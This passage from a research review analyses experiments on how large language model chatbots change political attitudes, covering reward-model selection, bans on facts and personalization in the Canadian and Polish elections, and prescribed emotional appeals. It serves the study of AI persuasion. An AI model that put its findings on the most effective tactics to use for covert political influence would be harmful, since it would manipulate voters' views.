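Comparisons between models are particularly prone to confounding, because a more capable model probably both knows more facts and argues better. When Hackenburg and colleagues related claims to attitude change across all conditions, adjusting for the number of inaccurate claims, the slope was 1.21 points per claim in the first round of the first experiment and between 0.31 and 0.49 elsewhere. That round compared 13 models of very different sizes, so part of the 1.21 probably comes from more capable models arguing better. Comparing instructions avoids this problem, since each instruction went to a similar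 mix of models.

### What else reward modelling may do

Reward modelling raised persuasion by 2.32 points and the number of claims by 1.15, or about 2 points per additional claim. That is nearly seven times the slope across instructions, which was 0.30 points per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues present the result as further support for the role of information, because claims and persuasion rose together. The joint increase is consistent with that role, but at 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims account for only about 15 percent of the gain in persuasion.

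The selection method might explain the rest. At each turn, a reward model, which was a version of GPT-4o, picked the most promising of 12 possible replies. It had learned from earlier conversations to predict, partway through a conversation, how persuaded the person would be at the end. The procedure therefore favours whatever went with persuasion in those earlier conversations, rather than facts as such. That could include a warmer tone or a reply that deals with the person's objection.

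The researchers also trained the reward model to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of enjoyment, argument quality and empathy. They added these tasks to prevent overfitting, but the tasks may also have made the model better at identifying replies that people would like.

The 12 replies the reward model chose from all followed the same instruction, so it could not switch from stories to facts and had limited scope to raise the number of claims. It could still select a better story or more relevant facts. If a conversation contains five claims and selection makes each worth 0.4 points more, the total effect rises by 2 points without any added claims. That gain would still come from information, but from its quality rather than its quantity.

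Participants' ratings offer some support for this. Reward modelling raised their agreement that they had learned a lot by 3.28 points. Across instructions, each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.40 points more persuasion, which predicts a persuasion gain of 1.3 points from reward modelling, more than half of the actual 2.32. Participants may have noticed an improvement in the information that counting claims misses, or they may have rated the conversation as more informative because it had persuaded them.

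### Noise and diminishing returns

The ratio of 2 points per claim could be off by chance. The standard errors are 0.22 for the 2.32 points and 0.08 for the 1.15 claims, which gives a rough 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 2.5 points per claim, still far above 0.30. About 9,600 people talked with an open-source model that used reward modelling and a similar number with one that didn't, so chance is unlikely to have distorted either average much.

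The equivalent ratio for developer-trained models is much less reliable. In the third experiment, reward modelling added 0.80 points and 0.32 claims, or 2.5 points per claim. But the interval for the additional claims runs from −0.01 to 0.65, and because it includes zero, the ratio could take almost any value. It is safer to estimate how much the claims could have contributed. At the usual slope, even 0.65 additional claims would add only 0.2 points, while the gain in persuasion was probably at least 0.33.

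Miscounting is another possible explanation, but it would have to be severe and selective. If GPT-4o missed half of the claims in every condition, the measured slope across instructions and the measured ratio for reward modelling would both be twice their true values, and they would still differ by the same factor. For reward modelling to match 0.30 points per claim, it would need to have added nearly 8 claims per conversation, of which GPT-4o counted only 1.15.

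Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. The open-source models may have made few claims before reward modelling, and the first few claims may persuade more than later ones. In the second round of the first experiment, for example, the deep canvassing instruction averaged 0.9 claims and the debate instruction 3.9, and the difference in persuasion was 1.8 points. Even if claims accounted for all of that difference, each additional claim added only 0.6 points. At that rate, the additional claims from reward modelling would add about 0.7 points, less than a third of the gain. Diminishing returns cannot explain the result for the social norms instruction, where more claims went with less persuasion.

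The slope may therefore mispredict the effect of a new intervention. Getting a chatbot to make ten fewer claims would not necessarily make it 3 points less persuasive, because the effect would depend on which claims it dropped and what it wrote instead.

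## Experiments that forbid facts or personalization

A knock-out experiment measures how much less persuasive a chatbot becomes when it can't use one of its tactics. Lin and colleagues ran two such experiments after their US election study. In Canada and Poland they forbade the chatbot to use facts, and in Poland they also tested forbidding personalization.

### What a ban measures

Random assignment prevents receptive people from ending up mostly with one version of the chatbot. But the chatbot replaces a forbidden tactic with something else, so the experiment measures

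loss = effect of the forbidden tactic − effect of whatever replaces it

If banning a tactic reduces attitude change only slightly, the tactic may do little or the model may have a good substitute. Suppose facts add 6 points of attitude change to a conversation, and a chatbot that can't use them tells stories that add 2. The ban then reduces attitude change by 4 points. If the chatbot's stories added 5 points instead, the ban would reduce it by only 1 point, even though facts would still add 6.

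Researchers still need tactic scores in these experiments, to check that the forbidden tactic declined and to see which others changed with it. A null result is not evidence about that tactic's effect if its use barely declined. If several other tactics declined too, researchers cannot attribute the whole loss in persuasion to any one of them.

### The Canadian and Polish elections

Both experiments took place before national elections in 2025. In Canada the chatbots argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. In Poland they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal mayor of Warsaw, or his conservative rival Karol Nawrocki. The procedure was much the same as in the US experiment, except that every conversation was about policy. A computer randomly chose the candidate, the chatbot's instructions and the model (GPT, DeepSeek or, in Canada only,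 Llama). Of the people who answered the initial questions, 1,530 of 1,694 finished the study in Canada and 2,118 of 2,380 in Poland. Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout rates differed between conditions.

The baseline instructions resembled those from the US experiment. In the no-facts version, the model was told to keep things general and avoid specific facts about the candidate's qualifications or policies. In the non-personalized version, the model received nothing the participant had said before the chat and was told to give reasons that would appeal to a broad audience. The non-specific version contained no advice on how to persuade.

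| Condition | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' audiences (points) | Change from baseline (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, baseline | 766 | 10.0 | |
| Canada, no facts | 764 | 4.2 | −5.9 (−9.3 to −2.5) |
| Poland, baseline | 523 | 9.9 | |
| Poland, no facts | 539 | 2.2 | −7.7 (−11.8 to −3.7) |
| Poland, non-personalized | 518 | 8.4 | −1.6 (−6.0 to 2.9) |
| Poland, non-specific | 538 | 8.1 | −1.8 (−6.3 to 2.7) |

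The gaps come from the preregistered regressions and apply to people with an average starting preference. As in the US, each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions, so a single chatbot accounts for about half of it. The changes from before to after the chat fit this, since each of the four chatbots in the baseline conditions moved people 4.6 to 5.2 points toward the candidate it supported.

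Forbidding facts removed 59 percent of the gap in Canada and 78 percent in Poland. The remaining 2.2 points in Poland may be zero, because the published standard errors imply an interval from about −0.2 to 4.6. Forbidding facts also reduced the gap by 6.2 points more than forbidding personalization did, with an interval of roughly 2.3 to 10.0.

Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot moved people toward him by only 0.4 points on average, and his own supporters moved 3.3 points away from him. Lin and colleagues attribute the supporters' shift to the chatbot, but part of it could be regression to the mean, because people who give a high rating the first time tend to give a slightly lower one the second time. The researchers offer that explanation for a drop in stated voting likelihood among Poles who had started at 100. Neither experiment had a group that chatted about a neutral topic, which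 would have shown how much supporters' ratings change without persuasion.

The evidence is weaker when the outcome is the vote people said they would cast. In Canada, compared with the opposing chatbot, the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of people choosing his party by 9.8 percentage points with facts and 2.9 without. Banning facts also reduced the pro-Carney chatbot's effect and both chatbots' effects on the first-round vote in Poland, but those three intervals include zero. Few people switch candidates after a short chat, so this measure needs larger samples than the 100-point scale.

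### What the coders found

The ban on facts brought evidence scores almost to zero. In both countries, it also reduced cognitive elaboration (prompting people to think critically with questions and evidence) and answering objections before the participant raised them. Lin and colleagues report in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that the models instead relied more on storytelling, building rapport, positive associations and stirring enthusiasm.

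In Poland, the ban on personalization reduced personalization and also empathetic listening, rapport, storytelling and relatable hypotheticals. Storytelling may have dropped because the baseline instructions recommended analogies and metaphors, and the non-personalized version left that advice out.

The published sample sizes also give a rough check on how well the ban on facts worked. A fact-checking model rated the accuracy of 2,978 messages from the baseline conversations in Canada, or about 3.9 per conversation. It rated 1,497 messages from a nearly identical number of no-facts conversations, or about 2 per conversation. If the unrated messages contained nothing to rate, about half of the no-facts messages still contained something the model treated as a claim. These claims may have been vague, like the remark in a published example that a leader has "a proven track record". The ban removed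 nearly everything a coder would call evidence, but probably not every factual claim.

### Forbidding facts or forbidding reasoning

Besides forbidding facts, the no-facts instructions said the model "MUST NOT use rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" or other reason-based strategies. An anonymous referee called this "extremely lobotomizing" and asked what an unspecific fact would be, since the model still had to focus on the candidate's qualifications. The referee thought the contrast might really be between concrete and abstract language, and asked for examples of the model's writing.

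Lin and colleagues replied that they had meant to suppress rational persuasion in general, which includes the use of facts. They pointed to the tactic scores and published two examples from Canada. In one, the chatbot compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, and then to a skilled gardener. In the other, it describes Poilievre's vision as "akin to charting a new course through turbulent waters". The referee accepted the revision.

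The examples show that the chatbot could still write coherent messages, but they don't separate the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning. A participant who asked how Carney would lower housing costs could have received a metaphor for an answer, which might fail to persuade because it contains no facts, because it contains no argument, or because it ignores the question. The no-facts version also dropped the baseline instructions to be informative and to address concerns and counter arguments "in a thoughtful and nuanced manner."

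The safest reading is that facts, reasoning and rebuttal together account for most of the persuasion in these conversations. Without them, the chatbot could still be polite, use what it knew about the participant, and draw on stories and emotion, but it was much less persuasive. This result doesn't show whether removing statistics while keeping the logic would make a chatbot less persuasive.

Lin and colleagues suggest that later studies could use instrumental variables to isolate single tactics. In its simplest form, this method divides the loss in persuasion by the fall in the tactic score. If a ban lowers the evidence score from 0.9 to 0.1 and the persuasive effect by 4 points, the estimated effect of a one-unit increase in the evidence score is 4 / 0.8 = 5 points. The calculation assumes that the ban affects attitudes only through evidence (the exclusion restriction). The coders' results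 contradict this assumption, because critical questions and pre-emptive rebuttals also declined.

Separating the effect of facts from the effect of reasoning would take at least two more conditions. In one, the chatbot could reason freely but not use names, numbers or events. In the other, it could list relevant facts but not draw conclusions from them. If persuasion fell only a little in the first condition but a lot in the second, the reasoning would matter more than the facts.

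People can also change their attitudes when a chatbot offers no facts. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 conduct motivational interviews, a counselling technique in which the interviewer draws out a person's own reasons for change. GPT-4 contributed no new information or arguments in these interviews, yet they were about as persuasive as its three other approaches, which did use arguments. Average shifts across the approaches ranged from about 2.5 to 4 points. Motivational interviewing may therefore be a better substitute for facts than analogies, such as comparing politicians to gardeners. The approaches that used arguments also moved people less than the chatbots in Canada and Poland did, so leaving out arguments could reduce persuasion by only a few points.

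### Eight versions of a conversation about conspiracies

Lin and colleagues adapted their no-facts instructions from *Just the facts*, in which Costello and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to try to talk 1,297 people out of conspiracy beliefs. The experiment had eight versions of the conversation, each changing particular features, with about 160 people per version if the groups were equal.

In some versions of the experiment, the researchers changed what participants expected, telling one group that the AI aimed to change their minds and asking another to debate it. Other versions changed how GPT-4 wrote, for example by making it concise or having it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief in the conspiracy still fell in these groups. The only version that failed to reduce belief was the one in which GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

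The version that only supplied information is especially useful because it keeps the facts and removes the effort to persuade, so its result doesn't depend on how the no-facts instructions were worded. It still persuaded people, which it shouldn't have done if facts only embellished skilled persuasion. The null result without counterevidence is less secure, since about 160 people are too few to rule out a small effect. That ban also used instructions similar to those in the Canadian and Polish experiments, so the agreement among the three results doesn't show that facts matter apart from reasoning.

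People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them might resist, or might go along with it to be helpful. The group that knew the AI's aim helps address this concern. Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the supplement, however, the researchers in the US experiment told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions afterwards. If the conspiracy result carries over to elections, this difference in what participants knew should matter little.

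Costello and colleagues also coded GPT-4's tactics and found that reasoning-based tactics were the only significant mediator of belief change. As in other analyses of this kind, the link may not be causal, because GPT-4 may have reasoned more with people who were willing to listen. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. This agrees with the experiment, although people may prefer to think that evidence, rather than flattery, changed their minds.

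Facts may matter more for conspiracy beliefs than for candidate preferences. The belief that the moon landing was staged is about what happened, so counterevidence bears on it directly. A preference for Carney over Poilievre also depends on values, party loyalty and impressions of character. This would fit the results, since persuasion disappeared without counterevidence in the conspiracy study but only shrank in the Canadian study, though the two studies also used different models and measured different outcomes.

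### Personalization in the US and in Poland

The results from coding tactics and from forbidding them are consistent for facts but seem to conflict for personalization. Personalization predicted larger attitude shifts in the US, but forbidding it in Poland made no significant difference.

One of the two explanations Lin and colleagues leave open is that personalization mattered more in the US. Voters there had heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, before they talked to the chatbot. A generic case for either candidate would have told them little they didn't know, so an answer to their particular concern may have been the only new thing in the conversation. Polish voters may have had more to learn from a generic case. If this explanation is right, the same ban on personalization would have reduced persuasion in the US.

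The other explanation is that the American association was not causal, in which case banning personalization in the US would have changed nothing.

Within Poland, the coding and the experiment agree, because personalization did not strongly predict attitude change in the coding either. The Polish experiment differs from the American association, and the difference could come from the country, the method or chance. An experiment that banned personalization in an American election would help explain it. However, the American chatbots' audiences differed by only 2.9 points, so the experiment would need roughly 6,700 participants to reliably detect the effect of a ban that halved this gap.

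The Polish result also does not rule out a benefit from personalization. The interval runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so the ban could have removed 60 percent of the baseline gap. That range easily includes a modest benefit of the size that the American coding might lead one to expect.

The experiment does show that a chatbot can be very persuasive without personalization. The gap in the non-personalized condition was 8.4 points (interval about 5.3 to 11.4), nearly three times the gap in the US. Lin and colleagues mostly interpret the result this way, saying that personalization isn't necessary for large effects. Personalization could still be useful when other tactics are weak. The non-personalized chatbot still used facts, as in a published example that recites Trzaskowski's record in Warsaw, and these may have made up for the lack of personalization. Only a condition that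 banned both facts and personalization could show whether each tactic compensates for the absence of the other.

The experiment also measured people's stated chance of voting. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the baseline chatbot arguing for him raised this by 4.4 points compared with the opposing chatbot, and the ban on personalization reduced the effect by 5.2 points (1.0 to 9.4). Among Nawrocki's supporters, the ban changed the corresponding effect by 4.5 points in the other direction, with an interval that includes zero. Because the two changes have opposite signs, chance seems more likely than a real effect on turnout, but they are still a reason not to assume that the result for candidate preference applies to every outcome.

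### What counts as personalization

Personalization can mean knowing something about a person before the conversation, or responding to what the person says during it. The ban in the Polish experiment removed both. The model didn't receive the participant's preference, voting intention, chosen issue or written answers. During the chat, it could briefly acknowledge each message but then had to return to its own points, without adjusting its tone or content. It also no longer had to discuss the issue the participant cared about most.

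Hackenburg and colleagues ran a narrower test in their 2025 UK study. They gave some models information about the user and withheld it from others, but every model could read and answer the user's messages. The information added 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), less than a twentieth of the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. No method of using it added more than 1 point in any of their experiments. The estimate is little help in judging the value of responding to people, because the comparison models did that too.

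The Polish result is compatible with the British estimate of 0.43 points per chatbot. Dividing the Polish loss of 1.6 points between two chatbots gives a benefit from personalization of about 0.8 points each, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.0 that easily includes the British estimate. To detect a benefit of 0.43 points per chatbot, the Polish experiment would have needed about 57,000 people in the two conditions instead of 1,041.

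*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. In the experiment, 900 people debated another person or GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each participant a side to defend, and the outcome was agreement with the opponent's side on a five-point scale. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 percent higher odds of producing greater agreement (26.0 to 160.7 percent).

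That comparison is with human debaters who had no information, so it combines the effect of personalization with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the six facts, GPT-4's odds were already 21.9 percent higher than the humans', although that difference could be due to chance. The facts themselves therefore raised the odds by about 49 percent (1.812 divided by 1.219). This estimate comes from about 300 debates and has a P value of 0.04, so its confidence interval almost reaches zero and includes benefits as small as the British one.

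*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2 percent as the gain over "a persuader operating without personalization data", without mentioning that this persuader was human. It also describes a consensus that personalization is decisive. Its own experiment cannot test that view, because every condition except a neutral control uses personalized messages.

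Salvi and colleagues also compared the language of the debates and found hardly any difference between GPT-4's arguments with and without the personal facts. If the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive, they changed something that word counts and style measures missed, such as which argument it chose. The same facts didn't make human debaters more persuasive. GPT-4's instructions also differed between the two versions, since the personalized one told it to use the information "astutely" to craft more persuasive arguments.

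### Tests that separate the parts

Argyle and colleagues designed their two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, to separate the effects of customization and interaction. One group read a generic message about immigration or education policy, and another read a message that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader's survey answers. Two more groups had six-turn conversations, one of them the motivational interview. The researchers predicted that the tailored message would beat the generic one and that both conversations would beat the tailored message. Instead, all four approaches were about equally persuasive, although the design could reliably detect differences of 2 points.

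That result is evidence against a large benefit from either kind of personalization, but the experiment was a weak test of tailoring. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the core argument of each text in one sentence, and the summaries from the different conditions overlapped heavily. The researchers regard this as a strength because the groups received similar content in different forms. But microtargeting might work by giving a parent one argument and a business owner another. If both received much the same argument in different words, the experiment mainly tested wording. It also could not have detected a benefit as small as 0.43 points.

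Personalization can also use signals that people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, and the model received these measurements in two of them. On a seven-point scale, attitudes moved 0.57 points (0.06 to 1.07) further toward the chatbot's position in those two conversations than in the others. People moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

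However, turning sensing off removed both the data and the model's instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. A preliminary test suggests that the combination matters. Judges who didn't know which version they were reading saw emotional adaptation in 99.6 percent of cases when the model had both, 15.1 percent with the instructions alone and 2.8 percent with the data alone. But the main experiment didn't test the instructions with someone else's heartbeat, which would have shown whether accurate signals were necessary. Sensing also made the chatbot ask fewer questions. On average, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent without sensing, and the conversations were slightly shorter. A more assertive style could have produced the shift by itself.

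The table puts the results side by side, on a 100-point scale where that is possible.

| Study | What personalization added | What the comparison model still had | Benefit of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Preference, main issue, written answers and freedom to respond | A brief acknowledgement of each message | 0.8 points (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Information about the user | The user's messages | 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
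| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | The participant's side of the debate | About 49 percent higher odds |
| Argyle and colleagues | Survey answers, for one message | Nothing about the reader | No clear difference |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate, pupil size and instructions to adapt | The participant's spoken replies | 9.5 points (1.0 to 17.8) |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from calling all of these "personalization". Hölbling and colleagues had little choice but to group them in their meta-analysis, which found only seven eligible studies and recorded personalization as yes or no. Among the tests of background information, the large British study found a small benefit, and the intervals of the others are too wide to contradict it. The physiological study is the outlier. The lower end of its interval is 1 point, which is above the British estimate. But the study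 had only 24 participants, and its interval may be too narrow because the usual formula for repeated conversations tends to understate uncertainty in small samples.

The choice of comparison group can also inflate the measured benefit of personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals matched to the reader, generic appeals, and appeals written for the wrong kind of person. The mismatched appeals did worst in both of its studies, but the matched appeals raised more money than the generic ones in only one. Without the generic appeals, both studies would have shown a benefit from personalization, although part of it would have come from mismatched appeals doing worse than generic ones.

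None of these experiments isolates the effect of responding to a person's own arguments and concerns, which is the tactic the American coding picked out. Researchers could test it by giving every chatbot the same background information and letting only half of them adapt their arguments to the participant's replies. All the chatbots would discuss the same issue and make a similar number of factual claims, so a change of subject or a shortage of facts could not explain a loss of persuasion.

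## Experiments that prescribe emotional, moral and other psychological appeals

Banning a tactic reveals little about its effect if the model rarely used it. To learn what emotional or moral appeals can do, researchers have to make the model use them, by randomly assigning an instruction such as "tell stories" and comparing it with other instructions. This measures the effect of the instruction, which depends on how well the model follows it and on what the model leaves out of the conversation as a result.

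### The eight instructions

The main experiment of this kind is part of the 2025 UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They gave each model an issue, a side to argue and one of eight instructions. The basic instruction said only to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each cast the model as a canvasser with one speciality, drawn from research on political persuasion. The last, called "mega", described all six specialities and let the model mix them.

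| Instruction | What the model had to do | Points gained over the basic instruction (95 percent interval) | Range across the four sets of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and expert opinion | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) | 1.41 to 2.81 |
| Mega | Mix the six approaches freely | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) | 0.86 to 1.87 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) | 0.72 to 1.97 |
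| Social norms | Show that similar or respected people agree | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) | −0.91 to 0.54 |
| Storytelling | Open with a short, emotional story about someone | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) | −0.80 to 0.75 |
| Moral reframing | Find out the user's moral values, then show that the stance fits them | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) | −1.82 to −0.25 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then offer evidence or anecdotes | −1.53 (−1.96 to −1.10) | −3.47 to −0.68 |

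(The last five intervals follow from the published standard errors.)

The basic instruction moved people by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the information instruction by 10.6. Deep canvassing, the least successful, must have moved them by nearly 7. Information had the largest effect in three of the four sets. In the fourth, which covered only ten issues, debate did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

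### The case for facts

Each instruction was randomly assigned to nearly 10,000 conversations, so neither chance nor a difference in audiences can plausibly explain the 3.8-point gap between information and deep canvassing. The model was most persuasive under the information instruction, the only one that steered it away from emotion, which told it to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals".

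The result for the mega instruction also suggests that psychological techniques add little to a factual argument. This instruction contained the full text of the information instruction, and the model could have ignored the rest, but it produced 0.9 points less attitude change than the information instruction alone.

More capable models also gained more from the information instruction. In the third experiment, it beat the average of the other seven instructions by 1.8 points for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 3.5 points for the March 2025 version and 5.0 points for GPT-4.5. When Lin and colleagues barred chatbots from using facts in experiments in Canada and Poland, the chatbots relied on stories and rapport instead, and their effect fell by more than half.

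This is good evidence that someone who wanted a 2025 model to change minds about British policy in a short chat should have told it to use facts. It does not establish that facts are more persuasive than psychological techniques in general. Hackenburg and colleagues write only that the techniques were less effective as these models carried them out, and they note that people may find an AI less empathic than a human. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, but gave them only a generic or an information-based prompt, so they did not test psychological techniques separately.

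### How the model carried out the instructions

The two instructions that did worse than the basic one both had the model begin by exploring the user's views, which left less time for argument. Participants did write more under deep canvassing, sending between six and seven messages each in the third experiment, compared with about five under debate. Listening does not necessarily make a model less persuasive, though, since the motivational interviews that Argyle and colleagues tested were about as persuasive as arguments.

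Moral appeals did not always do badly. The debate instruction, which gained 1.26 points, listed morality and fairness among the arguments the model could use, along with national greatness and a sense of crisis. A direct moral argument may work better than one the model can make only after the user reveals their values.

The storytelling instruction described the model's strength as communicating "authentic personal experiences" and directed it to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent that person. A personal story persuades partly because the listener believes the person in it exists, but many participants presumably knew they were talking to an AI, since the consent form had mentioned that the study might involve one. The norms instruction had a similar problem, because it directed the model to establish that it and the user belonged to the same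 community.

A chatbot can instead build on a story that the user has told. GPT-4o did this in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied. These replies, classed as personal stories, had the highest persuasiveness rating of its strategies, at 50 percent compared with 34 percent for logical appeals. The ratings come from only 73 people, all of whom had changed their opinion, so they don't show that such replies change minds. But they do suggest a form of storytelling that was barely tried under the UK instruction.

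Conversations under every instruction also included facts. The storytelling model was told to "weave relevant facts naturally into stories", and the norms model was told to quote statistics on local support. The experiment therefore compared conversations that had more facts with those that had fewer.

Three of the instructions in the third experiment happened to produce almost the same number of claims, about 12 or 13 per conversation. Compared with the basic instruction, mega gained 1.87 points, debate gained 1.16 and social norms lost 0.91. So the way the model argued made a difference of 2.8 points, as much as the information instruction gained over the basic one in the same experiment. Mega, the most persuasive of the three, was the one that allowed psychological techniques. However, the claims themselves may have differed. A statistic about how many neighbours support a policy is a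 weaker reason to support it than one about what the policy does.

### A setting that suits argument

Participants in these experiments know they are in a study, have just rated their views on a political issue, and probably expect more questions about it. This likely makes them pay attention to arguments, and dual-process theories predict that arguments matter most when people are paying attention. Someone scrolling through messages late at night may respond more to a frightening image or a friend's opinion.

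The UK conversations were short, and participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic payment. Some techniques need more time and have no equivalent in a single chat with a stranger, such as building trust over weeks, appealing to the wish not to disappoint someone, or telling a story that has more force because the listener knows the teller.

Typing also removes tone of voice, which carries much of the emotion in ordinary conversation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports an experiment with 616 participants, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. The experiment randomized whether the model argued that feminism had gone too far, argued that it had not gone far enough, or took no set position. It can't rank tactics because it randomized only the model's position. A spoken version of the eight-instruction experiment would give warmth and anger a better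 chance to persuade than text does.

### What models do without an instruction

On most subjects, models make few emotional appeals unprompted, which limits how far researchers can avoid clumsy instructions by studying those appeals instead. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) measured how often five models use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. They turned 40 Reddit posts from forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations into opening questions. A language model then played the user in 15 different styles, such as argumentative or venting. Testing all five models with and without an instruction to persuade produced 6,000 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash coded the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

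Without an instruction to be persuasive, the models used logical appeals in 68.9 percent of their turns and framing, the second most common technique, in 34.3 percent. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4 percent and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while prompting the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points, to 3.7 percent. An instruction to persuade, which most experiments in this field include, therefore makes models rely even more on the kinds of argument they already use most.

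Human replies to the same posts differed from the models' turns. Only 22.6 percent of 372 highly rated Reddit comments contained a logical appeal. Appeals to negative emotions were 10.3 percentage points more common in the comments than in the models' turns, and testimonials from non-experts were 7.8 points more common. Threats appeared only in the human comments.

In conversations about mental health, 53.1 percent of the models' turns contained encouragement, compared with 19.6 percent overall, and they also used affirmation and appeals to positive emotions much more often. Models can evidently produce emotional language readily when it suits the subject, but experiments on taxes and immigration give them little occasion to do so. A ranking of tactics from those experiments may therefore not apply to a conversation about an illness or a divorce.

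The simulated user's style affected the models' tactics less than the subject did, but still enough to confound a comparison of conversations. Models gave compliments 16.4 points more often when the user told anecdotes, and cited evidence 11.8 points more often when the user asked factual questions.

The audit's numbers warrant some caution. All but three of 7,657 turns contained at least one technique, but this reflects the breadth of the list as much as the models' behavior, since almost any reasoned answer contains a logical appeal. The models' replies also tended to be long, which left more room for techniques. To validate the method, two human coders labelled 53 replies. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.85 when each label had equal weight but 0.60 when each technique had equal weight. They must therefore have disagreed more about the rarer techniques,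 which include many of the emotional and social ones.

*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) uses the same list of 40 techniques in an experiment where people talked about sustainability with AI avatars, one of them a beluga whale. The coding covered only the avatars' words, in 481 conversations, and the paper uses it to suggest possible explanations, not to test them. A whale avatar may arouse sympathy before it speaks, which coding only the words would miss.

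### Emotional language and expressed personality

In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) compared prescribed emotional language with a rational style. They had 360 people each chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of GPT-4o, which asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Each version was emotional or rational, optimistic or pessimistic, and authoritative or submissive. The emotional versions used personal stories and expressions of grief or joy, and the rational ones used statistics and research. All eight versions could make things up. Participants then said how much of an imaginary €10 they would give.

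Donations did not differ significantly between the emotional and rational versions, or between the authoritative and submissive ones. People gave slightly more in response to the pessimistic versions than the optimistic ones, a borderline significant difference (p = .05).

This is weak evidence that emotional language makes no difference. Each style had about 180 participants, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. In the UK study, the gap between information and deep canvassing was only about 0.24, which an experiment of this size could easily have missed.

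The experiment's strength is that Genç and colleagues checked whether the chatbots had the intended styles. They first counted words in 800 generated replies. The emotional versions used more emotional words and the rational ones more numbers, but the authoritative and submissive versions differed clearly only in how often they used words like "I" and "me". Then 193 people who did not take part in the main experiment talked with the chatbots and tried to identify their styles. They recognized optimism or pessimism 89 percent of the time, emotional or rational style 74 percent, and authority or submission 59 percent.

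The check revealed a serious problem with some combinations that is not visible in the averages. Only 49 percent recognized the pessimistic, authoritative and rational chatbot as rational, and only 38 percent recognized its submissive counterpart, with "not sure" counted as wrong. Statistics about dying animals probably sound emotional. Half of the people in the rational group talked with a chatbot that most people did not perceive as rational, which would shrink any difference between the rational and emotional styles.

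The chatbots' styles affected people's impressions more clearly than their donations. Participants found the rational versions more competent, and the pessimistic ones less competent and less trustworthy. Overall, participants who rated a chatbot as more trustworthy and competent tended to donate more. If higher ratings caused larger donations, the pessimistic versions' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about €0.55. Instead, donations tended to be higher with those versions. Either pessimism raised donations in some other way, such as through distress or guilt, or generous people give friendlier ratings. Either way, ratings of a chatbot are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Wei and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, published in 2025 by members of the same group, in which varying emotional language and images changed trust and empathy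 but did not consistently change donations.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test of emotional appeals would first check, as Genç and colleagues did, whether readers can tell the emotional chatbot from the rational one. If they can't, there is no point in comparing the chatbots' effects.

The check should also cover quality, because a story can be recognizable as a story and still be dull. Independent readers could rate the model's stories alongside stories by experienced campaigners, without knowing who wrote each one. If the model's are much worse, a null result is evidence only about the model's writing. Researchers should also put equal effort into each tactic, for instance by piloting several versions of every instruction and keeping the best. The UK data allow a partial test of whether better execution helps, because the reward model could pick better stories without switching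 to facts. If storytelling was as persuasive as information when the reward model was on, poor execution would be part of the reason it was less persuasive without it.

An experiment on emotional appeals has to keep the number of claims the same with and without the appeal. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) shows one way to do this in a small, exploratory experiment on defence spending. Its chatbots presented consistent factual content and differed only in moral framing, with one emphasizing pacifist themes and the other fiscal conservatism. Researchers need to fix the facts in advance like this because participants otherwise influence how many claims a chatbot makes.

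Varying facts and stories separately would also show whether they compete at all. Suppose an experiment with four groups gave these persuasive effects:

| | Without stories | With stories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 claims | 6 points | 8 points |
| 15 claims | 9 points | 11 points |

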